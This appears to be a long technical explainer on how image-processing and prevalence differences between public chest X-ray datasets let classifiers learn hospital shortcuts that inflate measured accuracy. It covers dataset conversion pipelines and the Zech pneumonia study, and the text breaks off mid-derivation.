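# Shortcut learning in chest X-ray classifiers: how image processing differences between datasets inflate measured accuracy

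## Chest radiograph classifiers and how a shortcut arises

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is a grey-scale image of the shadow the chest casts on a detector when X-rays pass through it. It is the most common imaging examination in the world, according to *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019). Air stops little of the beam, so healthy lungs look dark, while bone, the heart and fluid look pale. Pneumonia typically appears as a pale patch in the lung, a pleural effusion as a pale layer of fluid at the base of the lung, and a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as a dark rim of air.

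Since 2017, several hospitals have released collections of more than 100,000 chest X-rays with disease labels, and researchers have trained neural networks on them to detect disease. Some of these networks approached the accuracy of radiologists on images from the hospital that supplied the training data, but many did worse on images from elsewhere, possibly because they had partly learned to recognise the hospital. Each hospital's machines and software leave a processing fingerprint in the image, which is a characteristic pattern of contrast, sharpness and compression. If a disease is more common among one hospital's patients than another's, the fingerprint helps predict the disease label.

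### From image to label

Chest X-ray classifiers are usually convolutional neural networks. The first layers slide small filters over the image, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a texture. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer turns them into a number *p* between 0 and 1 for each finding. For every training image, the training program computes a penalty of −log *p* if the label is positive and −log(1 − *p*) if it is negative, then shifts the filter weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. For a positive image, the penalty is 0.11 at *p* = 0.9 and 2.30 at *p* = 0.1. The penalty has no term for lungs or infection, so the network can learn any pattern of pixels that lowers it.

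Many studies in this field use DenseNet-121, a network design, with weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They also shrink the X-ray images. Originals measure about 2,000 by 3,000 pixels (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017, *ChestX-ray8*), but the pneumonia networks in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) received images of 224 by 224. Zech and colleagues suspect that shrinking removes fine signs of disease and so makes a network more likely to rely on other cues, though they did not test this.

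Labelling by hand is impractical at this scale, so software extracts the labels from radiologists' original reports. For ChestX-ray8, a collection of 108,948 frontal images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that later grew into ChestX-ray14, Wang and colleagues used software to search the reports for eight disease names and discard negated or uncertain mentions. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", for instance, "clear of" negates all three findings. They checked the software against human annotations of 2,435 reports from Indiana. Only 40 of these were annotated with pneumonia, and the software identified 93% of them, but a third of the reports it labelled as pneumonia did not have that annotation.

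Irvin and colleagues built a labeller for CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest radiographs from Stanford. It finds mentions of 14 observations in the summary of each radiology report, classes each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and merges the mentions into one label per observation. For example, it classes "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema" as uncertain. For pneumonia, 8.34% of training studies are labelled uncertain and 2.44% positive, so counting the uncertain studies as positive more than quadruples the apparent frequency of the disease.

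Similar software labelled two other large collections. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes 377,110 images from a hospital in Boston, and Bustos (2019), in *PadChest*, describes more than 160,000 from a hospital in Spain. The labels in all of these collections still contain errors. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reprint a Boston report on a lymphoma patient with fever. The radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the software failed to handle the negated mentions correctly and labelled the image as pneumonia.

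### Tests and scores

An internal test uses held-out patients from the same source or sources as the training data, and an external test uses patients from a source that supplied no training data. Suppose hospital A has 1,000 patients with one image each. A researcher trains a classifier on 700, uses 100 to choose settings and keeps 200 for the internal test. The external test uses 500 patients from hospital B.

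Prevalence is the share of images that carry the disease label. If 20 of the 200 internal test images carry it, prevalence is 10%. To turn scores into decisions, the researcher picks a threshold and flags every image that scores above it. If the classifier flags 16 of the 20 diseased images, its sensitivity is 80%. If it leaves 162 of the 180 healthy images unflagged, its specificity is 90%. Precision is the share of flagged images that carry the disease label. Here the classifier flags 16 diseased and 18 healthy images, so its precision is 16 out of 34, or 47%.

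Two other measures, the AUROC and the AUPRC, need no threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with 0.5 as chance. If two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the diseased image has the higher score in four of the six diseased–healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall (another name for sensitivity). A common way to compute it is to rank the images by score, highest first, and average the precision at each diseased image. In this example, the diseased images rank first and fourth, where precision is 1/1 and 2/4, so the AUPRC is 0.75. Its chance level is the prevalence, which is 0.4 here.

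The AUROC and AUPRC diverge when disease is rare. If each healthy image in the example appears ten times, the AUROC stays at 0.67 but the AUPRC drops to 0.55, because 20 healthy images now rank above the second diseased image. For this reason, Rafferty and Rajan prefer the AUPRC for uncommon findings, along with sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold.

### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. They place it between rules that only memorise the training images, which fail on any new image, and the intended rule, which works on new images even when conditions change. A shortcut works on new images only if they come from the same distribution as the training data.

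In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a small network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at top right or bottom left, and the moons at top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with this layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions. It could have solved the training task using shape, position or the number of white pixels, and nothing in the data indicated that the researchers meant it to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the penalty described above makes the problem worse because it encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

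For chest radiographs, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease and need not hold elsewhere. An internal test cannot expose it, and an external test can do so only if the cue changes between the two hospitals, which sometimes it doesn't. Chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, are the standard example. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks on up to 24,000 CheXpert images to detect pneumothorax. They then compared test sets in which all the diseased patients had a drain with sets in which none did. The AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. On NIH images, an external test, it was 0.81 and 0.66. Doctors at both hospitals treat pneumothorax with drains, so the cue was present in both datasets, and at both the networks were worse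 at detecting the disease in untreated patients, for whom detection matters most.

A chest drain is visible on a radiograph, but traces of image processing can spread across the whole image without being noticeable to the eye. Networks may also handle these two kinds of shortcut differently. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), a study of an image–text model, cites earlier work that traced uniform noise to a network's early layers and a small coloured square to its later ones.

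### Two conditions, two routes

A cue to an image's source can help a disease classifier only if the network can detect it in the image and it correlates with the disease label in the training data. Networks can generally detect such cues in chest radiographs. The cue can be as simple as average brightness, the example *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) gives for images from two manufacturers.

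Bayes' rule makes the second condition exact. Assume that, among diseased patients and among healthy ones, the source has no bearing on how the lungs look. Then

odds of disease = prior odds × ratio for the lung signs × ratio for the source,

where the ratio for a source S is P(S | diseased) / P(S | healthy). If all images in a dataset carry the same fingerprint, both probabilities equal 1, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay where they were. However conspicuous it is, such a fingerprint holds no information about who is ill within that dataset. It can inflate an internal score by two routes only.

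The first route is to pool sources with different prevalence. In this table, as in all those below, the counts are invented.

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 600 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 900 |

Hospital A supplies 80% of the diseased images and 40% of the healthy ones, and Hospital B supplies the rest. Knowing that an image came from A therefore doubles the odds of disease, while knowing that it came from B divides them by three. A classifier that ignores the lungs and gives every image from A the higher score correctly ranks the 48% of diseased–healthy pairs in which the diseased patient is from A and the healthy one is from B. It misranks the 8% in which the hospitals are reversed and ties on the 44% in which both images come from the same hospital. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70 on the combined data, but only 0.50 within either hospital.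 In the real data of Zech and colleagues, the same method reached an AUROC of 0.861.

If both hospitals had 250 diseased and 750 healthy patients, knowing the source alone would not help predict disease. But prevalence differs widely between public datasets. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a pneumothorax prevalence of 9.25% in CheXpert and 0.31% in PadChest, and a pleural effusion prevalence of 40.28% and 5.99%. In the extreme case, all the diseased images come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, so the source alone gives an AUROC of 1. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found several COVID-19 detectors with training data of this kind.

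The advantage disappears at a third hospital, and the harm depends on the images there. If they all resemble A's, every score rises by the same factor, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold produces many more false alarms. If some resemble A's and others B's for reasons unrelated to illness, the cue adds noise and the AUROC falls below what the lung signs alone would give. A network that relied heavily on the source for its internal test performance may also have learned the lung signs less well.

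A correlation in the data does not prove that the network uses it, so Compton and colleagues tested for use. They split the test images into a set that a guess from the hospital alone would get right (diseased at A and healthy at B, in the table) and a set that it would get wrong. Reliance on the hospital should raise accuracy in the first set and lower it in the second, whereas better reading of the lungs should not lower it in either. They added a second hospital's data to the training set in 108 combinations of hospitals and diseases. Accuracy fell for the worst-served group of patients in 47 of these, and 37 of those 47 showed the pattern expected from reliance on the hospital. This is good but indirect evidence of use, since the study did not alter the fingerprint itself. Compton and colleagues also caution that equal prevalence does not fully solve the problem, because it removes the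 overall correlation between hospital and label, but the two can remain dependent once the image is given.

A shortcut can also arise within a single hospital. Staff use portable X-ray machines at the bedside for patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department, so the type of machine correlates with how ill the patient is.

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Portable unit | 240 | 140 |
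| Fixed unit | 60 | 560 |

The rule "portable means diseased" has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 80% and an AUROC of 0.80. An internal test shows the same performance because the held-out patients were imaged on the same two machines. At a hospital that images everyone on one kind of unit, the AUROC drops to 0.50.

Zech and colleagues found a real example at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where the inpatient wards and emergency department used portable units from different manufacturers. The archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. A network told the two departments apart without error. Pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. But because 28,841 images came from the wards and only 2,235 from the emergency department, predicting pneumonia from the department alone would give an AUROC of about 0.51, barely better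 than chance.

Portable images also tend to differ in view, because the beam usually enters from the front (AP) rather than from the back (PA), as it does when the patient stands. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports that a pneumonia classifier trained to be invariant to view did better on images from outside hospitals than a standard one, which suggests that the standard classifier had relied on view. Some such correlations are harmless. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, point out that older adults are generally at higher risk of pneumonia, so a network that detects age may gain accuracy that carries over to other hospitals.

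### Losses that need no shortcut

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is weak evidence of shortcut learning, because other causes also produce drops. It takes separate evidence to show that a network can identify an image's source, that a disease classifier uses this information, and that this use explains the drop.

Covariate shift is a change in what the images look like while the relation between disease signs and labels stays the same. For example, a network that learned real lung signs only from hospital A's images, all processed the same way, would face covariate shift at hospital B, which exports its images with harsher contrast.

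| | Diseased images flagged | Healthy images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, internal test | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
| Hospital B, external test | 60 of 100 | 270 of 900 |

Processing differences caused the problem here too, but the internal result is still a valid measure of performance at A. In the pooled example, the AUROC was inflated and did not measure performance at either hospital. The terms used for these differences vary. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists differences between scanners as a common cause of covariate shift, whereas Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call them acquisition shift and use population shift for changes in age, sex or ethnicity.

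The patients can differ while the images and the classifier stay as they were. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the classifier at hospital A is right about 80 of the 170 images it flags. At a screening clinic where 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, the same rates give this result:

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 |

Precision and the AUPRC have both fallen, precision from 47% to 7%, but the AUROC has not changed. Adjusting the images would not help. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) argues for distinguishing the two kinds of shift because remedies for acquisition differences fail when prevalence has changed. Patients can also differ in how advanced their disease is, which does affect the AUROC because it changes how visible the disease is.

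Finally, hospitals can label the same image differently. For example, hospital A might count "possible pneumonia" as positive, while hospital B counts only definite cases.

| | Positive under B's rule | Negative under B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Positive under A's rule | 10 | 15 |
| Negative under A's rule | 0 | 75 |

A classifier that reproduces A's labels without error raises 15 false alarms by B's standard. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) consider such labelling differences, which they call concept shift, the main obstacle to transfer between datasets. When other groups relabelled NIH images for pneumonia, agreement with the original positive labels was as low as 10% on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. More than half of the findings Cohen and colleagues tested transferred well and the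 rest transferred erratically, which they would not expect from covariate shift alone.

The relabelling figures are hard to explain away. The second argument is weaker, since a change of contrast could easily hide a faint infiltrate but leave an enlarged heart visible. Most of their networks were also trained on one dataset at a time, so their results have little bearing on shortcuts that arise when researchers combine datasets. In combined data, a difference in labelling can itself create a shortcut. Zech and colleagues marked a Mount Sinai image as positive even if the report only raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the one behind the NIH labels. They name this as one likely reason for the gap in prevalence between the two hospitals. A network trained on images from both can exploit such a gap whether it comes from the patients or from the labelling rule.

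## How the public datasets processed their images

Several programs change an X-ray image after the hospital's detector records it and before a researcher downloads it. Images in each of the four large public datasets went through a different sequence of steps, and some of these steps leave a recognisable pattern in every image processed that way.

### From detector to download

A digital detector measures how much radiation reaches each pixel. The X-ray machine's software then turns these readings into a picture that a radiologist can use. It typically corrects for uneven detector elements, compresses the wide range of readings, balances the contrast between the lungs and the much denser heart and spine, and sharpens edges. Manufacturers use their own algorithms and hospitals can adjust the settings, so two machines can produce visibly different pictures of the same patient. The machine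 may also write text into the picture, such as the patient's orientation or the time. The text replaces the pixels underneath, so nobody can recover them.

The machine sends the result to the hospital's archive as a DICOM file, the standard format for hospital images. Chest X-rays commonly have 12 bits per pixel, which allows 4,096 grey levels. The file's header records how to display the pixel values, including whether low values mean black or white and which range of values, called the window, to spread over the screen's brightness range by default.

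Pixel values in these files have no fixed meaning. On a CT scanner, −1,000 stands for air and 0 for water, but chest X-rays have no comparable scale, as *WindowNet* (Wollek, Hyska and colleagues, 2023) points out. A value of 1,500 might be lung on one machine and heart on another. Anyone who converts the files to an ordinary image format therefore has to decide which values become black, which become white and how to space the rest. Most people who do this also reduce the image to 8 bits, or 256 grey levels, and many shrink it. They then save it as a PNG, which preserves every pixel value, or as a JPEG, which discards some detail to save space.

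### Three mappings of the same chest

Let *x* be a pixel's raw value and *y* its new value between 0 and 255. Linear rescaling stretches the image's own range, from its lowest value to its highest, over the new scale:

*y* = 255 × (*x* − min) / (max − min)

Windowing uses a chosen range instead. With a centre *C* and a width *W*, the range runs from *L* = *C* − *W*/2 to *U* = *C* + *W*/2. Every value below *L* becomes black, every value above *U* becomes white, and for the values in between

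*y* = 255 × (*x* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

Radiologists adjust the window, the range of pixel values displayed, by hand while they read an image. The human eye can distinguish only 700 to 900 shades of grey under ideal conditions, according to Wollek and colleagues, so a narrower window makes faint differences easier to see.

Histogram equalisation remaps the values so that the image uses all grey levels about equally often. Let *N* be the number of pixels, *n*(*x*) the number with value *x* or lower, and *n*₀ the number that share the lowest value. Then

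*y* = 255 × (*n*(*x*) − *n*₀) / (*N* − *n*₀)

The result depends on how many pixels are darker than a given one, and not on how much darker they are.

The table shows the results of all three mappings on an invented image of ten 12-bit pixels. The window has a centre of 1,680 and a width of 1,530, so it runs from 915 to 2,445. The first two drop decimals. Equalisation starts from the linearly rescaled 8-bit values and rounds to the nearest whole number.

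| Pixel | Raw value | Linear | Windowed | Equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air outside the body | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lung | 975 | 60 | 10 | 57 |
| Lung | 983 | 60 | 11 | 57 |
| Lung | 1,055 | 65 | 23 | 85 |
| Lung with a faint shadow | 1,135 | 70 | 36 | 113 |
| Rib | 1,615 | 100 | 116 | 142 |
| Heart | 2,015 | 125 | 183 | 170 |
| Heart | 2,095 | 130 | 196 | 198 |
| Spine | 2,415 | 150 | 250 | 227 |
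| Metal marker | 4,095 | 255 | 255 | 255 |

After linear rescaling, the faint shadow is 10 levels brighter than the darkest lung pixel and 55 levels darker than the nearest heart pixel. After equalisation, the gaps are 56 and 57, so the shadow is about midway in brightness between lung and heart. A filter that responds to brightness steps of a certain size would respond very differently to the two versions.

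Linear rescaling loses information because it maps 16 raw values to each grey level. The first two lung pixels, with raw values of 975 and 983, both become 60, and equalisation cannot separate them again. The window covers fewer raw values, so the two pixels get different grey levels.

Linear rescaling is also sensitive to a single bright object. Without the metal marker, the highest value would be 2,415 and the darkest lung pixel would rise from 60 to 102. With windowing, the other nine pixels would keep the same values.

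### What each dataset did

For ChestX-ray14, Wang and colleagues took the pixels from the DICOM files, rescaled them with the default window in each header and resized the images to 1,024 by 1,024. The rescaling discarded any detail outside the window and made the hospital's display settings, which can differ between machines and examinations, a permanent part of the images. Resizing an original of 2,000 by 3,000 pixels replaces about six old pixels with each new one. The software must also squeeze, crop or pad such an image to make it square, and the paper's section on image processing does not specify which. The section does not mention bit depth or equalisation either. Wollek and colleagues give the depth as 8 bits, and Google Cloud, which offers access to the dataset, lists the format as PNG.

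MIMIC-CXR-JPG has by far the best documentation of the four. The Boston hospital also publishes the original DICOM files, as MIMIC-CXR, and the JPEG version is a convenience copy. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* describes the conversion, and Johnson, Lungren and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG*, repeat it on the release page and link to the code. The steps were as follows:

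1. The team collected DICOM files from the hospital archive for patients admitted to the emergency department between 2011 and 2016.
2. An algorithm searched each image for text and blacked out a box around anything that looked like a date or a patient identifier. It left radiological text, such as orientation marks, in place.
3. The software library pydicom read the pixel values from the file.
4. The software subtracted the image's lowest value, divided by the highest remaining value, scaled the result to between 0 and 255 and dropped the decimals. This is the linear rescaling above, and it reduced the image to 8 bits.
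5. If the header said that low values meant white, the software inverted the image.
6. The image library OpenCV equalised the histogram, with the aim of enhancing contrast.
7. OpenCV saved the image as a JPEG with a quality setting of 95 out of 100.

The conversion did not resize the images or use the window in the header. The documentation appears to contain two mistakes. Its introduction mentions 12-bit JPEGs, although step 4 produces 8-bit values. It also says that inversion makes air white and the area outside the body black, but that area is also air.

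The second step left some text in the images that could also serve as a cue. Two people checked each of 6,900 images for remaining identifiers and sent 180 of them for a second review, some because of text such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit). The reviewers found no protected information in any of them, so a ward's name can stay in an image. A classifier that detected the name would have information about how ill the patient was.

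The CheXpert paper (Irvin and colleagues) does not describe how Stanford exported its images, and the only image size it reports is the 320 by 320 pixels that the networks received. Two years later, three of the dataset's creators helped write a datasheet, *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021). It describes two versions of the dataset, both made up of JPEGs with 256 grey levels. The large version keeps the images at their original size and takes up 440 GB, while the small one reduces them to about 390 by 320 pixels and takes up 11 GB. The datasheet does not explain how the original values were converted to 256 levels, so users cannot tell from it whether Stanford applied a window, linear rescaling or equalisation. The conversion software is not public. The dataset also does not identify the X-ray machine behind each image, so researchers cannot use it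 to compare machines within the hospital.

According to the datasheet, Stanford would not publish the raw images because of privacy concerns. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) later released 223,228 images as DICOM files with up to 47 header fields each. Researchers can now convert these images themselves, but earlier CheXpert results are based on the undocumented JPEGs.

For PadChest, Bustos rescaled the images with the window in the DICOM header "when available" and kept their original size. Bustos did not describe how images without a stored window were processed, so the dataset may contain two groups with different contrast. Bustos also excluded every file whose header marked low pixel values as white. A similar rule at Mount Sinai might have removed every emergency department image, because the archive stored them with black and white reversed. The PadChest files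 are 16-bit PNGs of varying size, according to Idiap Research Institute's *Source code for mednet.data.classify.padchest* (2023), the documentation of a program that loads them. A 16-bit file can hold 65,536 grey levels, but an image converted from a 12-bit original uses at most 4,096.

| | ChestX-ray14 | MIMIC-CXR-JPG | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per pixel | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
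| Intensity scaling | Default DICOM window | Lowest to highest value of each image | Not documented | DICOM window, when available |
| Equalisation | None mentioned | Yes | Not documented | None mentioned |
| Size in pixels | 1,024 × 1,024 | Original | Original, or about 390 × 320 | Original |
| File format | PNG | JPEG, quality 95 | JPEG | PNG |

No two of these datasets processed their images in the same way. Rafferty and Rajan note that most public chest X-ray datasets do not document their acquisition settings or processing, which makes technical biases hard to identify or correct. Even the MIMIC-CXR-JPG documentation covers processing only from the hospital archive onward, omitting what the X-ray machine did earlier.

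### Traces of equalisation, resizing and compression

Equalisation moves all pixels of one grey level together, so it cannot spread them over several levels. Suppose levels 60 and 61 of an 8-bit image each hold 2% of the pixels. Equalisation places them about 0.02 × 255 ≈ 5 levels apart, for example at 100 and 105. Levels 101 to 104 stay empty, because no pixel had a value between 60 and 61. Where levels hold few pixels, neighbouring levels merge instead. The histogram of an equalised image therefore has gaps between its bars, which reveal the equalisation.

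The MIMIC-CXR-JPG conversion produced comb-like gaps in the histogram because it reduced the images to 8 bits before equalising them. If the software had equalised the 12-bit values directly, the 2% of pixels would have been spread across about 16 raw values, each landing about a third of a grey level from the next, and few gaps would remain.

Shrinking an image by averaging neighbouring pixels fills the gaps between pixel values. For example, two pixels with values of 100 and 105 become one pixel of 102 or 103, a value that no pixel had before. When a 2,000 by 3,000 image shrinks to 224 by 224, each new pixel replaces about 120 old ones, so few gaps can remain. The gaps can survive if the software instead picks one pixel from each group and discards the others.

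JPEG compression blurs the comb in another way. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. A block of only two pixels would have two patterns, with strengths equal to the pixels' average and half their difference. For pixels of 100 and 105, these are 102.5 and 2.5. With a step of 2, they round to 102 and 2, so the decoded pixels are 100 and 104, and the second now falls in the gap between the original values. At a quality of 95 the steps are small, so decoded values stay close to the originals and fill narrow gaps, but wide gaps may remain as dips.

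An equalised image has roughly as many dark pixels as mid-grey and bright ones, and its average value is close to 128 whatever the exposure, unless a black border takes up much of the frame. Shrinking or compressing the image barely changes this distribution but can fill in the grey levels that equalisation left empty, so a network that receives small images is more likely to pick up the overall distribution than the missing levels.

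Compression and resizing also leave traces. JPEG rounding can produce faint steps at the edges of the compression blocks, forming a grid with lines 8 pixels apart. Shrinking a JPEG from 2,000 pixels across to 224 reduces the spacing to 0.9 pixels, and the grid disappears. In the small version of CheXpert, the shorter side is 320 pixels, so shrinking it to 224 leaves a spacing of 5.6 pixels, which a network's filters could in principle detect. Two researchers who start from different versions of CheXpert may therefore train on images with different traces, even if both report using it at 224 by 224. Resizing also affects sharpness. ChestX-ray14 images typically shrink twice, once before release and once in the researcher's own program, and the result may differ from that of a single reduction.

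### What a classifier loses with the grey levels

These conversions can also affect how well a classifier detects disease. In 2023, Wollek and colleagues tested this with the 12-bit DICOM images from Boston. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect 14 findings in images of 224 by 224 pixels and measured the mean AUROC on the dataset's own test set.

The mean score was 0.759 with 8-bit images and 0.772 with 12-bit images. Scores improved for 12 of the 14 findings, with the largest gains for fracture (from 0.664 to 0.710) and pneumonia (from 0.659 to 0.698). They fell slightly for atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung) and pleural effusion.

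The team then applied a single window to all the 12-bit images, trying many combinations of centre and width. The best, centred at 2,500 with a width of 3,000, gave a mean AUROC of 0.775, barely higher than with no window. Different findings did best with different windows, much as radiologists change the window according to what they are looking for. For lung lesions, the best window raised the AUROC from 0.682 to 0.720, but for pneumonia even the best window did slightly worse than the full range.

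This suggested that a network should receive several windows at once. Apart from clipping, a window multiplies each pixel by one number and adds another, so training can adjust both numbers along with the network's other weights. WindowNet puts 14 such windows in front of the DenseNet and blends their outputs into the three channels that the DenseNet takes as input. For comparison, the team trained a version with the same extra layers but no clipping.

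| Input and network | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| 8-bit, standard network | 0.759 |
| 12-bit, standard network | 0.772 |
| 12-bit, best single window | 0.775 |
| 12-bit, extra layers without clipping | 0.790 |
| 12-bit, WindowNet | 0.812 |

The paper's main reported gain, from 0.759 to 0.812, combines three changes. The move to 12 bits accounts for 0.013 of it, the extra layers for 0.018 and the clipped windows for 0.022. The last figure may overstate the benefit of windowing, because WindowNet started from windows that had done well in the previous experiment, while the version without clipping started from random weights. Results also varied by condition. The score for pneumothorax rose from 0.802 with 8-bit images to 0.886 with WindowNet, but the score for fracture fell from 0.664 to 0.615.

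The results support the view that bit depth and windowing change what information a classifier can use, though the size of the effect is uncertain. All the images came from one hospital, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, which matters for a difference as small as 0.013. It also doesn't explain how the 8-bit images were made. If they were the equalised JPEGs, the first comparison measures the effects of equalisation and compression as well as bit depth. The 12-bit images may also preserve more traces of the machine that took them, as well as more lung detail. Since the type of machine can correlate with how ill a patient is, an internal test cannot show how much of the improvement comes from signs of disease.

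Wollek and colleagues chose the Boston data because they knew of no other large public collection at full bit depth. CheXpert Plus has since made it possible to repeat the experiment with images from a second hospital.

### Conversions by researchers

Researchers who combine datasets usually process the images again, also in differing ways. Cohen and colleagues cropped images to a central square, resized them to 224 by 224 and scaled the pixel values to between −1,024 and 1,024. *TorchXRayVision* (2021), which describes a widely shared software library that grew out of this work, explains that the scaling uses the range a file format allows, not the lowest and highest values in the image, to avoid raising contrast arbitrarily. MIMIC-CXR-JPG does use the image's own lowest and highest values. In the ten-pixel image, removing the metal marker therefore changes the darkest lung pixel from 60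 to 102 after MIMIC-CXR-JPG's linear rescaling and from 57 to 64 after equalisation, but leaves it unchanged under the library's rule.

The library's rule also works poorly for 16-bit files that use only part of their range. If an image's pixel values go no higher than 4,095, the rule places them all between −1,024 and −896, the darkest sixteenth of the scale. An otherwise identical image from an 8-bit file could fill the whole scale.

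Some researchers equalise all the datasets they use. *Collaborative Training of Medical Artificial Intelligence Models with non-uniform Labels* (2022) reports applying the Boston recipe of linear rescaling and equalisation to five datasets, including MIMIC-CXR-JPG, which had already been equalised. Equalising an image a second time changes almost nothing, because each pixel still has the same number of pixels darker than it. In ChestX-ray14, the default window had already clipped any values outside its range, and the recipe could not restore them. Equalisation does remove some obvious differences between datasets. *Debiasing pipeline improves deep learning model generalization for X-ray based lung nodule* (2022) describes two collections that were easy to tell apart by brightness and contrast until the researchers equalised them.

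Other differences depend on which copy of a dataset a researcher downloads. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, obtained three of their four datasets from the original providers but used a PadChest copy that had already been processed with TorchXRayVision and had smaller images than the rest. They resized all the images to 512 by 512 pixels and saved them as JPEGs with the same compression setting, but their networks could still identify which dataset an image came from. Using the same file format did not remove the effects of earlier processing, since the Boston and Stanford images had already undergone JPEG compression before release. One PadChest copy on Academic Torrents, made for use with TorchXRayVision, has images of 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging such an image to 512 by 512 cannot restore the lost detail, so it would look softer than an image reduced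 to that size from a full-size original.

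## Pneumonia detection across three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (PLOS Medicine, 2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on images from two American hospital systems, separately and together, and tested them on images from a third. The study made source shortcuts widely known in radiology research. In its most informative experiment, the team changed how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia and kept most other things the same.

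### Three collections of images

The 158,323 frontal images came from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age in years | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Images labelled as pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |
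| Who or what read the reports | Software | Software trained on hand-labelled reports | Human curators |

Pneumonia was about 28 times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the NIH images. The team split the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into training (70%), tuning (10%) and test (20%) groups, and reserved all the Indiana images for the external test. They trained each network, a DenseNet-121, to detect pneumonia and eight other findings at once, because they expected the other findings to help with training. The comparisons cover only pneumonia.

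### Internal and external scores

The table gives the AUROC for each combination, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | 0.773 (0.766–0.780) | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | 0.862 (0.856–0.868) | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |
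| Both | 0.733 (0.703–0.762) | 0.805 (0.796–0.814) | 0.931 (0.927–0.936) | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) |

The networks trained on X-rays from one hospital did significantly worse at the other. They also scored slightly lower at Indiana than on their internal tests, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so those differences could easily be due to chance.

The network trained on both hospitals had the highest internal score in the study, 0.931, but scored significantly lower at Indiana, at 0.815. When tested on each hospital's patients separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained on each hospital alone. It had the highest score of the three networks at Indiana, although the confidence intervals overlap widely. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is mostly a sign that the internal score was too high, because the network ranked patients about as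 well at Indiana as at Mount Sinai.

To imitate a screening programme, Zech and colleagues set a threshold on each test set that caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. At these thresholds, the jointly trained network left 71% of the healthy images unflagged on the combined test set, but only 23% at Indiana, where just 1.3% of the images it flagged carried the pneumonia label.

The predicted probabilities transferred even less well than the rankings. A calibration slope of 1 means that predicted and observed risk rise at the same rate. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH images and 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai images.

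### The score of a classifier that knows only the hospital

In the invented example of hospitals A and B, a classifier that scored every image from A higher than every image from B reached an AUROC of 0.70. Counting pairs in the same way gives a general formula. Let A be the hospital with the higher prevalence, *a* the share of diseased images that come from A, written P(A | diseased), and *b* the share of healthy images that come from A, written P(A | healthy).

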